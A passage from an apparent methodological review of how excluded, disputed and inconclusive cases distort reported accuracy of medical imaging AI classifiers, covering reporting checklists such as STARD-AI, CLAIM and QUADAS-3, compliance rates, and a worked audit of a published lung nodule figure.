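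### The objection that unreliable labels add noise

Vote shares reduce but do not remove the label noise that leads many developers to exclude disputed cases. If 60% of all radiologists would call a nodule malignant, the share among five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so a three-to-two vote could easily go against the majority view among all radiologists.

This is a good argument for reporting a result without the disputed cases, but not for reporting only that result. An evaluator who keeps the cases can publish both figures with almost no extra work. A developer comparing two programs may prefer the figure without the disputed cases, while a hospital that will use the program on every patient needs the figure that includes them. Nobody can calculate that second figure if the benchmark maker has deleted the cases.

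Lionetti and colleagues also recommend reporting soft and ordinary measures together and commenting on any change in ranking. They ask benchmark makers to release every reader's answers, or at least the vote shares, though they note that privacy rules may sometimes prevent this.

### Exclusions, difficulty and inconclusive results

A flow diagram shows how many cases entered a study and how many left at each step. For the running example, it would start with 1,000 nodules, then show the 580 with a label and the 420 without (360 subtle and 60 obvious), and then the 100 that the evaluator drew for follow-up. It should also give the classifier's answers for the unlabelled nodules, 121 malignant and 299 benign. The evaluator can produce these answers without labels, and readers need them to calculate worst-case bounds on sensitivity and specificity.

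When accuracy is reported by difficulty, a hospital can adjust it for its own patients. If 60% of the hospital's nodules are subtle, the expected accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%, or 80%, provided that its subtle nodules resemble those in the test set. The hospital could not calculate this from a single figure of 85%.

A classifier may also fail to give an answer. Pavlou and colleagues recommend a table with a third row for such cases, as in this example with 200 nodules.

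| Classifier | Malignant | Benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant | 28 | 14 |
| No answer | 4 | 6 |
| Benign | 8 | 140 |

Ignoring the ten unanswered nodules gives a sensitivity of 28/36 (78%) and a specificity of 140/154 (91%). Pavlou and colleagues advise a conservative rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts every unanswered case as an error. Under this rule, sensitivity falls to 28/40 (70%) and specificity to 140/160 (87.5%). If the reference test can also be inconclusive, the table needs a third column.

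### What the current standards require

These studies are subject to reporting checklists, which cover whether a paper describes what the researchers did, and risk-of-bias tools, which cover whether what they did could have distorted the result. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing the two.

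STARD-AI is the newest of the main checklists for diagnostic accuracy. More than 240 people helped develop it, and it adds or changes 18 items in a 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests in general (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). The item on eligibility is one of only four existing items that changed, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the checklist. The 2024 version of CLAIM, which covers AI in medical imaging, has 44 items (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*). TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that estimate a patient's probability of having or developing a disease.

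*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for reviewers to assess the risk of bias in published accuracy studies. It replaces the previous version's section on "flow and timing" with one on "analysis". Reviewers now judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. An estimate that excludes indeterminate nodules could therefore receive a different judgement from one in the same paper that includes them. Reviewers also describe an ideal trial for their question and compare the real study with it. The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, specifies that they do this once per review and draw a flow diagram once per study.

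The STARD-AI entries below follow the wording in one study's completed form, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

| Standard | Exclusions | Missing or inconclusive reference results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STARD-AI | Authors list inclusion and exclusion criteria separately, in the order applied, for both patients and data (item 7), and draw a flow diagram (item 24) | Authors state how they handled indeterminate results (item 19) and missing data (item 20), for both the tested program and the reference standard |
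| CLAIM 2024 | Authors give their criteria (item 8) and the number of cases excluded under each, with a flowchart or similar diagram (item 35) | Authors describe how they handled missing data and what bias any imputation may introduce (item 12), and how they measured or resolved disagreement between readers (item 18) |
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors give eligibility criteria, describe the flow of participants and explain why they omitted any data | Authors describe how they handled missing data |
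| QUADAS-3 | Reviewers draw the study's flow diagram and judge the risk of bias from its choice of participants | Reviewers judge the risk of bias from the definition of the target condition and from the analysis |
| US Food and Drug Administration, 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests | Manufacturers account for everyone tested and everyone omitted from the final analysis | Manufacturers should not discard the new test's equivocal results when they calculate accuracy |

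The agency's 2007 guidance predates modern image classifiers and applies to diagnostic tests in general. The agency also provides iMRMC software for studies in which several readers assess the same cases. The software accounts for chance variation between readers and cases but cannot replace missing labels.

The three reporting checklists are about disclosure, so a developer could exclude every indeterminate nodule and still comply with all the items on exclusions by reporting it in the right place. Other items relate more closely to how exclusions affect the score. STARD-AI includes the severity of disease among patients who have it (item 26a) and whether the dataset matches the population in which doctors will use the program (item 28). CLAIM includes identifying the groups of patients for whom the model worked best and worst (item 38).

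### How often studies comply

Fewer than half of the 421 medical imaging studies covered by *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) explained how they handled missing data. Fewer than half included a flow diagram, and fewer than half analysed the cases that the model got wrong. The review, the largest of its kind, combined item-by-item assessments against the 2020 version of the checklist. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it.

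Many of those studies appeared before the checklist was published in 2020. Compliance was higher afterward but showed no clear upward trend in the following years, except that flow diagrams became more common.

Reviews of single fields found that an even smaller share of studies explained missing data. The share was 8% of 325 studies in *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025), 11% of 36 studies of torn knee ligaments in *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection*, and 21% of 34 imaging studies in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*. Only 18% of the imaging studies in the radiotherapy review reported how much their readers varied.

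These percentages do not show how many studies lost labels, because "missing data" also includes missing scans and patient details, and some papers that don't mention missing data may have had none. But a reader cannot tell those papers from ones whose authors dropped hundreds of cases. A statement that a study followed CLAIM is not much help either, since Kachmar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that authors often said this without supplying a completed checklist.

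### Auditing a published accuracy figure

A reader can check most published figures with a few numbers from the paper. One example is the 91.5% accuracy that *Probabilistic Radiomics* reported for lung nodules in 2019.

1. Compare the number of cases collected with the number scored. The study had 2,635 nodules and scored the 1,183 less ambiguous ones, or 45%.
2. Find out why the others are missing. Here the researchers left them out for being ambiguous, so the figure is probably too high.
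3. Calculate the extremes. The classifier was right about roughly 1,082 nodules, so its accuracy on all 2,635 is between 41% and 96%.
4. Work out how well the classifier must do on the missing cases to be useful. To reach 80% overall, it would have to be right about 71% of the ambiguous nodules.
5. Look for evidence about those cases, such as a random sample with follow-up or results by difficulty. Accuracy on the least clear of the scored nodules is a weaker substitute, and probably still too optimistic.
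6. Check whether the score ignores unanswered cases. The network declined to classify 73 nodules. If all of them were among the 1,183 and count as errors, the lower limit in step 3 falls to 39%.
7. Check where the reference labels came from. Here they were radiologists' malignancy scores, not confirmed diagnoses.
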